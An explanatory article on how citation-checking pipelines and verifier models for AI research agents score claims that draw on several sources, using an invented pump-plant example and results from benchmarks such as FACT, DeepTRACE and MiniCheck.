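# How citation checks penalize claims drawn from several sources

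## What a citation check tests, and which claims need several sources

A research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching for documents, reading them and writing a report that cites them. In a citation check, a second model, called the verifier, compares a claim in the report with the cited source text and decides whether the text supports it. A claim is any statement that someone could check against sources, often a single sentence. Developers use the verdicts to grade finished systems and to compute a reward for training new ones.

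The test is simplest for a restatement, a claim that repeats or paraphrases one document. But people ask for research reports largely because they want someone to combine information from several documents. A claim that does this may follow from the documents together even though no single one supports it, so a check can reject a sound claim.

### From a question to a reward

*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these systems, divides the agent's work into planning queries, acquiring information, managing memory and generating the answer. DR Tulu-8B, an open model trained for the task in *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), follows a very simple version of this process. At each step the model thinks, calls a tool, cites or answers. Text returned by a tool is added to the model's context, and the process ends with the answer. In the answer, citation tags wrap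 each claim and identify the snippet that should support it.

Other systems divide the work among several agents. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a system in which reader agents extract information from documents, an aggregator merges the extracts into a mini-report, and a writer composes the final text and ties every claim to its sources. Because the extracts are merged before the writer starts, the facts behind a single sentence may come from several sources.

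In *TROVE*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had annotators trace sentences in summaries and answers back to their source sentences. When the input held several documents, an English sentence drew on 1.97 source sentences on average and a Chinese one on 2.98. These averages don't give the share of claims that need more than one source, because two source sentences can be in the same document.

The checking pipeline splits the report into claims, either by treating each sentence as a claim or by having a language model extract them. It then passes each claim to the verifier along with source text. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines the verifier as a function v(c, p) of a claim c and a passage p. The function returns 1 if the passage supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't, and some verifiers add a score between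 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of support. In an example from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a report calls the Taylor series "a finite sum of terms" and cites an online calculus textbook. The verifier returns a 1 for relevance, because the textbook covers Taylor series, and a 0 for factual support, because the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum.

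The function v(c, p) takes one passage. If a report cites three sources for a claim, a pipeline can run a single-source check, which calls the function once for each source. Or it can run a joint check, which calls the function once with the whole cited set (all the sources that the report cites for that claim) as the passage. A sample prompt in *AttributionBench* (2024), a benchmark for verifiers, sets up a joint check by concatenating all the cited evidence in its reference field.

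Verifiers make mistakes even on easy material. A false rejection is when a verifier labels a claim "not supported" although its sources support it, and a false acceptance is the reverse. Goo and colleagues ran five verifiers on identical agent outputs and got unsupported-citation rates from about 3% to about 18%. On 208 claim-passage pairs with human labels, the most lenient verifier accepted 90% of the supported claims and caught 54% of the unsupported ones, while the strictest accepted 25% and caught 97%. They attribute most of the spread in unsupported-citation rates to false rejections by strict verifiers. These tests used one passage per claim, so they don't measure any further errors that arise when a claim draws on several sources.

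Developers mostly turn verdicts into a reward by averaging them. In the DR Tulu recipe, a judge model rates whether a claim's cited snippets, taken together, support it fully, partially or not at all. The average over all claims supplies most of the citation reward, the part of the training reward that comes from citation checks. A separate rubric reward scores the report against a list of task requirements. *Thomson* (2026), an account of how developers trained a large model, likewise describes averaging a weight for each claim's outcome. Leung and colleagues trace such rewards to WebGPT, an early browsing model rewarded according to human preferences between cited answers, and to later work that replaced the human with a model scoring whether a quotation supports a claim.

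Training applies this reward to the policy, which is the agent's own model regarded as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. DR Tulu-8B learned through a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical problems. For each question the policy writes a group of outputs (64 of them in the mathematical work), and each output earns a reward. The method then computes an advantage for each one:

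advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes every token of an output more likely if the output's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four reports answer the same question, each makes ten claims, and the reward is the share of claims that the verifier accepts. Three reports score 1.0, and the fourth scores 0.9 because the verifier rejects one of its claims. The mean is 0.975 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so the first three reports each get an advantage of about +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. That negative advantage applies to every token of the fourth report, including those in its nine accepted claims. A real reward has other components that can dilute or cancel this effect. But the formula gives the same result whether or not the verifier was right to reject the tenth claim.

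### Entailment and attribution

"Supports" is usually defined as entailment, a word researchers use in a stricter and a looser sense. In the strict sense, a text entails a claim if the text cannot be true while the claim is false. Researchers in language processing normally use the looser sense. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier, 2017) quotes the standard version, in which a text entails a statement if people who read the text would typically infer that the statement is most likely true. For citation checks, it is convenient to use a sense between the two, in which a text entails a claim if the text, supposing it is true, leaves no reasonable room for the claim to be false. The word "reasonable" allows for ordinary background knowledge, such as the fact that a closed factory makes nothing, but not for guessing.

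*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines the standard that much later work on citations adopts, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). It applies to a statement s that a reader can interpret on its own, given the time of speaking. "He was 25 years old" doesn't qualify, because a reader can't tell who "he" is. The system supplies s with a set of source parts, P. The statement is attributable to P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s".

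P is a set, so it can contain several passages, and the definition doesn't require the words of s to appear in any of them. Rashkin and colleagues explicitly allow multi-hop reasoning over the parts, including arithmetic. In one of their examples, the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films are given as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. They don't exclude such a claim, but they list it among the hard cases because the judge has to add the times, know that the trilogy consists of those three films, and assume that all three times are for the theatrical editions.

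AIS also tests whether P supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. A statement that repeats an error in P can still pass, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to other measures.

Instructions to actual verifiers can be narrower. *AttributionBench* prompts the model to break the claim into components and accept it only if the reference "directly and explicitly" supports each one. The prompt allows "unambiguous implications" but cautions against inferring too much. A verifier that follows this to the letter could have every source it needs and still reject 558 minutes, because no running time on the page is 558. Checking whether the sources support each component is different from checking whether they support the claim when taken together.

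### Four claims about a pump plant

The following example is invented. A company makes pumps, one model of which is the X200, and a research agent has found five sources:

- **A:** The Lund plant makes all of the company's X200 pumps.
- **B:** The Lund plant stayed closed from March to June 2025.
- **C:** The Lund plant's output in 2023 was 400 pumps.
- **D:** The Lund plant's output in 2024 was 500 pumps.
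- **E:** In July 2025 there was a shortage of X200 pumps.

Take A to hold throughout 2025, "closed" to mean that the plant made nothing, and the figures in C and D to cover pumps of every model. The agent could then write any of these:

| Kind of claim | Claim | Sources needed | What each source supports alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | The Lund plant makes all of the company's X200 pumps and stayed closed from March to June 2025. | A, B | A supports the first half, B the second. |
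| Deduction | The company made no X200 pumps in April 2025. | A, B | A: any X200 pumps came from Lund, which may have run in April. B: Lund made nothing in April, but another plant may have made X200 pumps. |
| Aggregation | The Lund plant's output rose 25% from 2023 to 2024. | C, D | C: the starting level. D: the final level. Neither supports a change of any size. |
| Non-deductive inference | The closure probably caused the X200 shortage of July 2025. | A, B, E | A: where X200 pumps come from. B: a closure. E: a shortage. None supports a cause. |

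The conjunction is the easy case because it joins two assertions with "and", and each has a source that states it. Union coverage here means that every part of a claim appears in at least one of the cited sources. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) discuss a similar case, a sentence crediting cycling with better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol. One cited page supports the cardiovascular claim and another supports the cholesterol claim, so each page partially supports the sentence and together they fully support it. They add that systems "should not be penalized for aggregating information from multiple citations".

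The deduction can't be split the same way. "The company made no X200 pumps in April 2025" makes one assertion, and neither A nor B states it. A and B are the premises from which someone derives the claim. They aren't parts of it, because a part of a claim has to follow from the claim. Someone who learns only that the company made no X200 pumps in April can't conclude that Lund is the sole maker, or that Lund closed; perhaps the company has three X200 plants and all of them were on strike. The aggregation can't be split either. It is derived as (500 − 400) / 400 = 0.25, but a rise from 800 to 1,000 is also 25%, so neither 400 nor 500 is part of what the claim asserts. Both claims are examples of joint entailment, which means they follow from the sources combined, even though no source states any part of them.

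The deduction can also be divided into parts that each need only one source, if it is first reworded. "The company made no X200 pumps in April" is equivalent to "it made none at Lund, and it made none anywhere else", where B supports the first half and A the second. The same is possible for any claim c that follows from A and B together, because c is equivalent to the pair "A or c" and "if A, then c"; A alone supports the first of these and B alone the second. So the statement that only the conjunction divides into singly supported parts holds for parts that the sentence itself asserts, which are what a claim extractor produces, but not for every logical equivalent. To think of dividing the world into Lund and everywhere else, one must already have seen how A and B combine, which is the step the check was supposed to test.

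Union coverage normally implies joint entailment, since sources that separately establish each part of a claim together establish the whole. On the looser "most likely true" sense of entailment, this can fail in borderline cases. Two parts that are each 90% likely may be only 80% likely to both be true, and the probability can be much lower for a claim with many parts. Joint entailment doesn't imply union coverage, as the deduction and the aggregation show.

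A claim can combine true premises and still not follow from them. "Output of X200 pumps rose 25%" uses the same plant and the same two figures as the aggregation, but it doesn't follow, because C and D count every model and Lund may make others besides the X200. A establishes only that no other plant makes X200 pumps. The deduction would also be unsafe if A described the company as it was in 2022, because a second X200 plant could have opened by April 2025.

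The causal claim differs from the other three. It assumes that there was a closure, which B states, and a shortage, which E states. These parts can be separated out, but no source states the remaining causal link between them. A, B and E don't jointly guarantee that link either, since all three could be true even if the real cause was a jump in orders or a supplier that ran out of seals. The sources do make the closure a good explanation, and the word "probably" limits the claim to roughly that. Many readers would accept the claim under the looser sense of entailment, but it fails under the strict sense. Under AIS, the result depends on the level of confidence chosen for the hearer, and people who design checks disagree about where to set it.

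There is some evidence from outside citation checking that verdicts on single texts don't settle what the texts entail together. Lai and colleagues took sets of four captions written by different people for the same photograph, paired each set with another short description, and asked annotators whether the captions entailed the description, contradicted it or left it open. For 1,000 of these items, they also had annotators label the description against each caption alone. In 21.8% of those items, none of the four single-caption labels matched the label for the full set. For example, annotators judged that "The team waiting" was left open by each of four captions about football players but entailed by the four together.

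They then tried to recover the joint label from the single ones. A majority vote got 34.6% of items right, and a slightly more complex rule that weighed entailments against contradictions got 41.7%. Answering "contradiction" every time would be expected to score about the same, since 41.6% of the training items carry that label. Photo captions are very different from research sources, and the 21.8% mixes all three labels, so it doesn't estimate how often a citation check would wrongly reject a claim. But people assigned the single-caption labels in this experiment, and even a pipeline with a flawless verdict on each source separately would still have lacked information needed to judge the sources together.

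## How checks that take one source at a time score a multi-source claim

A single-source check pairs each claim with each source the report cites for it, then averages the verdicts on those pairs. A claim with three citations counts three times in the average, and each verdict is based on only one of the three pages.

### Three checks that score pairs

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, designed a check called FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness) for their benchmark of 100 research tasks. It works as follows:

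1. A language model extracts statements from the report, along with the web addresses that the report cites for each one.
2. The model looks for statements that share an address and describe exactly the same fact, and keeps only one of them.
3. A web reader downloads the text of each cited page.
4. The model decides whether the page gives sufficient evidence for the statement. The only possible verdicts are "support" and "not support".
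5. The pipeline counts the pairs, N, and the supported pairs, S. The report's citation accuracy is S/N, or 0 if it has no pairs.

The published accuracy is the mean over all tasks. A second metric, effective citations, is the mean of S. Perplexity's research agent scored 90% accuracy with 31 effective citations per task, Google's scored 81% with 111, and OpenAI's scored 78% with 41.

Du and colleagues compared the verifier with human judgments on 100 random pairs. It agreed with 96% of the human "support" labels and 92% of the "not support" labels. But the people were also judging pairs. In the pump example, anyone who reads only source B, which reports the Lund closure, should say it doesn't establish that the company made no X200 pumps in April 2025, so a more accurate verifier would reject that pair more reliably.

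In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) present DeepResearch-ReportEval, a framework that scores support on three levels instead of two. When a claim cites several sources, the verifier judges it against each one separately and gives 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for no support. The average support score is the mean over all claim-source pairs, and the strong support rate is the share of pairs that score 1.

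Their prompt allows a fair amount of inference. A page fully supports a sentence if the verifier can reach it "through reasonable inference from multiple information points in the web content". The deduction about April could therefore score 1 if A and B were on the same web page, but it gets partial support at best when they are on separate pages. The score depends on how the facts are spread over web pages, which doesn't affect whether the claim follows from them.

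Fan and colleagues also publish averages from which the share of partial verdicts can be calculated. The reports from Google's agent had a strong support rate of 0.55 and an average support score of 0.46. The difference is the share of pairs that scored −1, so about 9% of pairs had no support and the remaining 36% had partial support. For OpenAI's agent, the same subtraction gives 22% with no support and 7% with partial support. Under this prompt, the premises of a multi-source claim should mostly be scored as partial support, since each one is relevant but insufficient. But a page that supports half of a carelessly cited sentence gets the same score, and the published figures don't distinguish these cases.

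*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) arranges the verdicts in a matrix with a row for each statement and a column for each source. A cell contains 1 if the source supports the statement and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier fills in the whole matrix, so it also checks statements against listed sources they don't cite. This took about 80,000 judgments for 2,727 answers. On 100 statement-source pairs, the correlation between the verifier's verdicts and human labels was 0.62.

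A second matrix records which statements cite which sources. Citation accuracy is the share of citations for which the support matrix contains a 1. A statement counts as unsupported if its row in the support matrix contains no 1s.

The diagram that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues use to explain these metrics includes a statement that cites two sources, neither of which supports it alone. A claim deduced from two sources together would produce the same pattern. This statement is the only unsupported one of the six relevant statements, and it accounts for two of the three inaccurate citations. Citation accuracy in the diagram is 4/7, and without this statement it would be 4/5. The matrix doesn't show whether the two sources support the statement together, because each cell contains a verdict on only one source.

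Their framework also includes a metric called source necessity, which is the size of the smallest group of sources that includes at least one supporter of every supported statement, divided by the number of listed sources. A source that serves only as a premise for a deduction supports no statement on its own, so its column is empty and it can't be in that group. The metric therefore counts it as dispensable, even though the deduction depends on it.

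### Conjunctions and claim extraction

In the pump example, the sentence that combines Lund's role as the only X200 plant with its closure fails against A and against B, but each half passes against its own source. Whether the check accepts the sentence therefore depends partly on whether the pipeline splits it before pairing claims with sources.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues don't split a claim that combines two sources. Their extraction prompt instructs the model to copy each sentence unchanged. Their verifier prompt allows the answers "full", "partial" and "none", but the matrix has only two values, and they don't explain what happens to "partial". If it counts as support, the claim passes against either source, but sentences that are half wrong would pass too. If it counts as no support, the claim fails against both.

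The other two frameworks are less clear on this. Fan and colleagues don't print an extraction prompt, but they tell the verifier to evaluate each "information point" in a sentence and check that the page supports all of them. That instruction would be unnecessary if every extracted claim contained a single fact, so the verifier probably receives at least some conjunctions whole. Du and colleagues write that FACT extracts "discrete statements", which could mean either sentences or separate facts. The prompts they print don't clarify this because they are for grading report quality.

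Under pair counting, splitting the sentence isn't enough. If both halves keep both citations, there are four pairs, and the verifier should reject two of them: the first half against B and the second half against A. The sentence then scores 2/4, which is better than 0/2 but still looks like poor citation. To get 2/2, the extractor also has to match each source to the right half. Sometimes the position of the citations shows which half each supports. But Du and colleagues standardized the reports from language models with built-in search by putting the citation markers at the end of the sentence, where their position doesn't show this.

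None of this helps the deduction or the aggregation, which give an extractor nothing to split.

### Taking the best single score

One possible repair is to accept a claim as soon as any one of its sources supports it. If v is the verifier's verdict and claim c cites the sources s₁ to sₖ, the claim's score is then:

maximum score = max { v(c, s₁), v(c, s₂), …, v(c, sₖ) }

The unsupported-statement metric of Narayanan Venkit and colleagues is equivalent to this rule, applied to all listed sources: a row has a maximum of 1 unless it is empty. The score from a joint check, by contrast, is:

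joint score = v(c, s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ)

where "+" means placing one text after another.

The maximum rule fixes one problem with pair counting. If a claim cites both A and B, and A fully supports it, the maximum rule gives the claim full credit, whereas pair counting records one success and one failure. The maximum rule also accepts a conjunction once an extractor has split it, because each half needs only one supporting source. But the deduction still scores 0, because each source scores 0 on its own, while a good verifier that reads both sources together gives it a 1.

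Replacing the maximum with a more sophisticated formula doesn't help. The claim that output of X200 pumps rose 25% doesn't follow from C and D, because their figures cover every model. The verifier's separate verdicts on this claim are 0 and 0, the same as on the deduction, which is sound. Any formula whose only input is the separate verdicts, whether an average, a majority vote or a trained classifier, has to give both claims the same score, so it must be wrong about one of them.

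Replacing the verdicts with probabilities doesn't help either, because the separate probabilities can be the same whether the sources together prove the claim or refute it. Suppose a plant has two production lines, each equally likely to be running or idle on any given day, independently of the other. The claim is that both lines were in the same state on Monday. One source reports that line 1 was running, which on its own leaves the claim at 50%. A second source reports the state of line 2, which on its own also leaves the claim at 50%, whether the line was running or idle. Together, the two sources prove the claim if line 2 was running and refute it if line 2 was idle.

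With a perfect verifier and strict entailment, the maximum rule's only mistakes are false rejections, because a claim that follows from one source still follows when others are added. Real verifiers also produce false acceptances, and under the maximum rule each added source is another chance for one. FACT's verifier accepted 8% of the pairs that people had labeled "not support". If mistakes at that rate were independent, an unsupported claim with three citations would pass about 22% of the time (1 − 0.92³).

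### One deduction in a report

Suppose a report contains nine claims. Eight are restatements, each citing one page that supports it. The ninth is the deduction about April, which cites both A and B, so the report has ten claim-citation pairs. The table compares this report with one that omits the deduction and one that replaces it with separate restatements of A and B. It assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes and that no other source in the report states the deduction.

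| Report | Citation accuracy by pairs | Effective citations | Share of claims accepted by the maximum rule | Share of claims accepted by a joint check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight restatements and the deduction | 8/10 | 8 | 8/9 | 9/9 |
| Eight restatements only | 8/8 | 8 | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| Eight restatements, plus A and B restated separately | 10/10 | 10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |

Only the report with the deduction tells the reader that the company made no X200 pumps in April, yet it gets the lowest citation accuracy. The count of effective citations doesn't compensate for this, since deleting the deduction leaves the count at 8 and replacing it with its premises raises the count to 10. If a developer used these scores as a reward, both changes would increase it.

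Under pair counting, citing more of a claim's premises also lowers the score. If an answer has n supported restatements and one multi-source claim that cites k sources, none of which supports it alone, citation accuracy is n/(n + k). With eight restatements, accuracy is 80% if the claim cites two sources and 73% if it cites three. If the agent cites only one of the premises, accuracy rises to 89%, but the reader can no longer check the reasoning from the citations.

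On the three-level scale, the result depends on how the verifier treats a premise. Fan and colleagues reserve −1 for pages that contradict the sentence or contain nothing related to it. A and B are both related to the deduction, so a verifier that follows the prompt should give each of them 0. The average support score is then 8/10 = 0.8. A stricter verifier that gives both −1 would lower it to (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The other two reports score 1.0 either way. When A and B get 0, the loss of 0.2 is a tenth of the scale's range from −1 to 1, compared with a fifth under FACT's binary rule. Deleting the deduction would still raise the score.

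A report can also get 10/10 under FACT by restating A and B with their citations and then adding the deduction without one. FACT forms pairs only for statements with a cited address, so the deduction doesn't enter the score. *DeepFact* (2026), a paper on checking the factual accuracy of research reports, criticizes checks against cited sources more generally for missing uncited claims, which are often the ones that agents synthesize across documents. This version of the report may well be the clearest for readers, because the premises are right next to the conclusion, but the check would also miss an unsound conclusion in the same position. The matrix method of Narayanan Venkit and colleagues does examine uncited statements, and it would count the deduction as unsupported.

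Citation accuracy, counted by pairs, is a reasonable measure of how often a single click is enough to confirm a sentence. Someone who reads the deduction and clicks on the citation to B finds a page that never mentions the X200, and may wonder why it is cited. But citation accuracy is a less reliable measure of how many claims are unsupported, or of how well a model reads its sources. Du and colleagues take the higher citation accuracy of Perplexity's agent as a sign that it is better than Google's and OpenAI's agents at recalling relevant content from the text it retrieves. That may be right, but multi-source claims could also explain the gap between Perplexity and OpenAI. Suppose their agents were equally accurate on ordinary pairs, and Perplexity's wrote no multi-source claims. OpenAI's lower score would then follow if about 14% of its pairs belonged to sound claims that no single source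 supports, a share that FACT doesn't record.

### Search depth and factual accuracy

The same ambiguity affects *Cited but Not Verified*, an audit of 14 models by Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026). They had the models write cited reports on 130 research questions, then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant to the sentence citing it, and whether the page supported the facts in that sentence. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. Scores on the third test, factual accuracy, were lower, ranging from 39% to 77%.

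They then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. Factual accuracy fell for both:

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 45.9% | 43.0% | 38.0% | 35.5% | 37.2% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 74.4% | 69.2% | 61.2% | 61.7% | 58.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. In their view, as the number of pages grows, the models still find relevant ones but get worse at reporting what is on them.

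Their pipeline parses the report into sentences, without separating conjunctions, and attaches the links to them. A verifier then judges each sentence-link pair separately, even when a sentence has several links. A pair passes if the page supports the facts in the sentence or at least agrees with them. It fails if the page contradicts those facts, doesn't mention them or leaves them in doubt. Neither A nor B settles whether the company made X200 pumps in April, so the deduction would most likely get two zeros. No later step considers the two pages together.

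The scoring rule could therefore explain part of the fall. A model that can make 150 tool calls has many more pages to combine than one that can make only two, so it may write more sentences that draw on several pages, or attach more links to each sentence. Either change would lower the measured accuracy even if every sentence were sound.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect would need to be to explain the whole decline. Suppose that sound multi-source claims account for none of the pairs at two tool calls, and that accuracy on all other pairs stays the same. For Claude Opus 4.6, 28% of the pairs at 150 calls would then have to belong to such claims (1 − 57.9/80.0). If the sentences making these claims have three links each and all others have one, they would be about 11% of sentences, which is plausible for a research report. For GPT-5.4, the corresponding figures are 79% of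 pairs and 55% of sentences. It's unlikely that more than half of its sentences were sound claims that no single page supported, so most of that decline probably has another cause.

The relevance scores don't help to decide between the explanations. At every search depth, at least 92% of the cited pages were relevant. One would expect this both if the pages were premises, each on the right topic but insufficient alone, and if the models were misreporting them.

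The pipeline's parser could also lower scores in a similar way, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it. Onweller and colleagues chose this rule since models often use one reference for several related sentences. But if a paragraph opens with an uncited deduction and then states its two premises, each with its own link, the parser may attach only the nearest link to the deduction. The verifier would then judge the deduction against one premise, even though the paragraph cites both.

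Onweller and colleagues don't report the number of links per sentence or the number of pairs at each search depth. Some of the samples may be small. 11 correct pairs out of 14 would give 78.6%, and 11 out of 19 would give 57.9%, although larger samples could produce the same percentages. With the underlying data, one could calculate accuracy at each depth for sentences with only one link. If accuracy fell just as steeply for those sentences, scoring multiple links separately could not be the main cause of the decline.

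## Why verifiers reject valid combinations even when they are given every source

A joint check gives the verifier every cited source, but the verifier may still reject the deduction about April. Some pipelines cut the sources into pieces and score each piece separately, or pass on only the passages that most resemble the claim, so the verifier may not see premises A and B together. A verifier that does read both premises may fail to combine them, or may follow instructions to accept only what a source states outright.

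### Scoring in chunks

Many early verifiers were natural language inference (NLI) models, classifiers that decide whether one text entails another. They were trained mainly on pairs of sentences and performed poorly on long documents. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a news article and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the article. An NLI model given both full texts assigned a 91% probability that the article entailed the summary. *SummaC* instead splits both texts into sentences, scores every pair and keeps each summary sentence's highest score. The three sentences scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which exposed the unsupported one.

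This method applies the same maximum rule to sentences instead of sources. If a pipeline joins A and B into one text before running it, the method separates them again, and the deduction gets the same low scores as in a single-source check. Laban and colleagues mention that the model might miss the support for a summary sentence that combines several article sentences, because it is given only one of them at a time. They also built a version that replaces the maximum with a learned function of all the scores, but it has the same limitation.

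On their benchmark, splitting helped most with a weaker model that couldn't handle long text. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries. With the maximum rule, an NLI model trained on one standard dataset scored 57.4% when it compared summary sentences with whole articles and 70.3% when it compared them with single article sentences. After training on a second dataset as well, the model scored 73.1% with whole articles and 72.1% with single sentences. The learned function scored highest, at 74.7% with blocks of two article sentences, so splitting still had some value.

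According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore, a later verifier, splits the source into larger chunks of roughly 350 tokens, compares each claim sentence with each chunk and keeps the highest score. It can therefore combine two premises if they are in the same chunk. If chunk boundaries fall at random, premises 100 tokens apart share a chunk about 71% of the time (1 − 100/350), and premises more than 350 tokens apart never do. Premises from two long web pages would almost never share one.

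*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small verifier of the same name, explicitly assumes that a single document is enough to validate any supported claim. The verifier therefore applies the maximum rule across documents. The paper adds that one could instead append several documents to a single input, but that none of the datasets it studied made this necessary. None of those datasets requires evidence from different documents, as the paper's limitations section states, so the benchmark couldn't have shown how much the assumption hurts the verifier's performance.

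Current language models can read many web pages in one input, so a joint check no longer needs these designs. However, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-written search answers on Reddit, still used MiniCheck as one of its two verifiers.

### Premises that don't resemble the claim

When the cited pages are long, a pipeline may give the verifier only a few passages, usually those most similar to the claim. This works much better for restatements, which tend to share words with their sources, than for the deduction "The company made no X200 pumps in April 2025". Source A mentions X200 pumps, but source B, "The Lund plant stayed closed from March to June 2025", has little in common with the claim apart from the year. A sentence about April sales of the X200 would rank above B, although it would be useless as evidence. The verifier would then receive A without B and would be right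 to reject the claim on that evidence, but the final score would count the claim as unsupported even though A and B together support it.

Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of loss in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, using Wikipedia articles about 1,485 people. They split the articles' sentences into small claims. For each claim with a cited source, GPT-4o-mini picked up to three source sentences that together gave the strongest evidence for or against it. The researchers then used the claim as a search query and counted how many of those sentences appeared among the top five results from the same source. The search methods included BM25, which ranks text by the words it shares with the query, and Rank1, a reasoning model that assesses the relevance of each of BM25's top ten sentences and reorders them.

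| Sentences in the evidence | Found by BM25 | Found after Rank1 reorders the results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7% | 90.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 75.4% |
| 3 | 48.3% | 58.6% |

The top five has room for all three sentences, so lack of space doesn't explain the drop. Walden and colleagues suggest that support is often compositional, meaning that a sentence may provide little or no support unless combined with another. Rank1 helps at every level, but it scores sentences one at a time, and B looks relevant only to a reader who already knows A.

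The problem is worse for a joint check than the table shows, because missing one premise is as bad as missing both. If BM25 finds 66.1% of the sentences in two-sentence sets, it finds the complete set for at most 66.1% of the claims, and possibly for as few as 32%. If these claims are typical, a verifier that read only the top five sentences and made no mistakes would therefore reject at least a third of the supported claims that need two sentences and at least half of those that need three. These bounds assume that each claim needs every sentence in its set. That won't always be true, because GPT-4o-mini was choosing the strongest evidence and may have included a sentence that added support but wasn't necessary.

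Passing on longer passages would include some premises that shorter ones leave out. When a claim had several evidence sentences, they were 8.7 sentences apart on average. Walden and colleagues object that longer passages make the evidence harder to locate, but this matters less to a verifier that only has to return a verdict. Longer passages don't help when the premises are on different pages, a case the Wikipedia test doesn't cover because it searches one source at a time.

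A stronger verifier can't make up for poorly selected evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt with different evidence for 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark. The model judged 55 claims correctly with the benchmark's own evidence, but only 24 with passages selected by TF-IDF, another word-matching method. With no evidence, it judged 51 correctly. On 55 climate claims, the gap was much smaller. The model's accuracy was 70.9% with the benchmark's evidence, 60.0% with the selected passages and 69.1% with none.

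The paper concludes that retrieval is the bottleneck even for a frontier model. Without evidence, the model could judge most of the AVeriTeC claims from memory, and giving it poor passages made it do worse. Being misled by poor passages is a defect in open-ended fact-checking. But in a citation check, the verifier is supposed to judge the text it is given rather than rely on memory, so errors in selecting passages will affect the score even when the verifier follows this rule. The samples are small, and the experiment doesn't separate claims that need several sources from the rest.

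### Few combined claims in the data

If every premise does reach the verifier, the next question is whether it has learned to combine them. *MiniCheck* tackled this with synthetic training data. Applied to the pump example, its main method would run as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes a pair of sentences, such as A and B, that support the claim only in combination.
2. GPT-4 writes a document that contains both sentences but doesn't state the conclusion. The document and the claim form an example with the label "supported".
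3. GPT-4 writes another document without one of the two sentences. If a check confirms that the remaining facts don't support the claim, this forms an example with the label "unsupported".

A second method starts from human-written text and removes one sentence at a time. Together the two methods produced about 14,000 examples. The largest MiniCheck model, trained on these and 21,000 examples from an existing NLI dataset, reached 74.7% balanced accuracy on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, close to GPT-4's 75.3%.

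This training teaches the model to recognize when premises within one document together entail a claim, and that half of the premises aren't enough. The deduction should therefore still fail under the maximum rule.

LLM-AggreFact gives limited information about whether a model can combine evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning and a verdict for 30,400 of the benchmark's examples, which come from nine datasets. They kept the 24,100 reasoning traces whose verdict matched the dataset's label. By reading a sample of 1,000, they identified six patterns of reasoning:

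- **Direct extraction:** finding a passage that states or contradicts the claim.
- **Nuance and implication:** accepting support that the text gives without saying it outright.
- **Absence of evidence:** noticing that the document lacks the necessary information.
- **Synthesis:** combining information from several sentences or sections.
- **Scope mismatch:** noticing that the claim is broader or narrower than the text, or adds to it.
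- **Step-by-step verification:** checking the parts of a procedure or sequence.

Direct extraction dominates, with 27,988 instances. That figure can't be converted into a share of examples, because it exceeds the number of traces and the paper doesn't explain how instances were counted. Synthesis is much less common overall, but its frequency varies widely, and it occurs in about half of the cases in AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries. Step-by-step verification is rare in every dataset, reaching at most about 0.9%. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that high scores on the benchmark mostly reflect an ability to find and match text. All the synthesis they describe takes place within one document, so even AggreFact-CNN doesn't test claims that need several sources.

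The researchers' method may make synthesis look rarer than it is. All the traces come from GPT-4o-mini, and they discarded the 21% of examples where its verdict disagreed with the label. If the model tended to reject sound combinations, they would have removed those examples before counting. They also acknowledge that sorting the traces into patterns took some subjective judgment.

In Rao and Callison-Burch's opening example, a document gives the boiling point of water as 212F, and the claim is that water boils at 100C. A MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters rejected the claim. ClaimTrace, a verifier with 1 billion parameters that they trained on their traces, converted the units and accepted it. Its reasoning was partly wrong, though, because before the conversion it wrote that 100C is equivalent to 100F.

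On LLM-AggreFact, ClaimTrace made errors of "insufficient aggregation" on 4.6% of all examples, failing to combine information from several sentences. On another 5.3%, it showed "lexical overlap bias", accepting a claim because the wording resembled the document. On a benchmark of mathematical claims, insufficient aggregation accounted for 22.7% of its errors.

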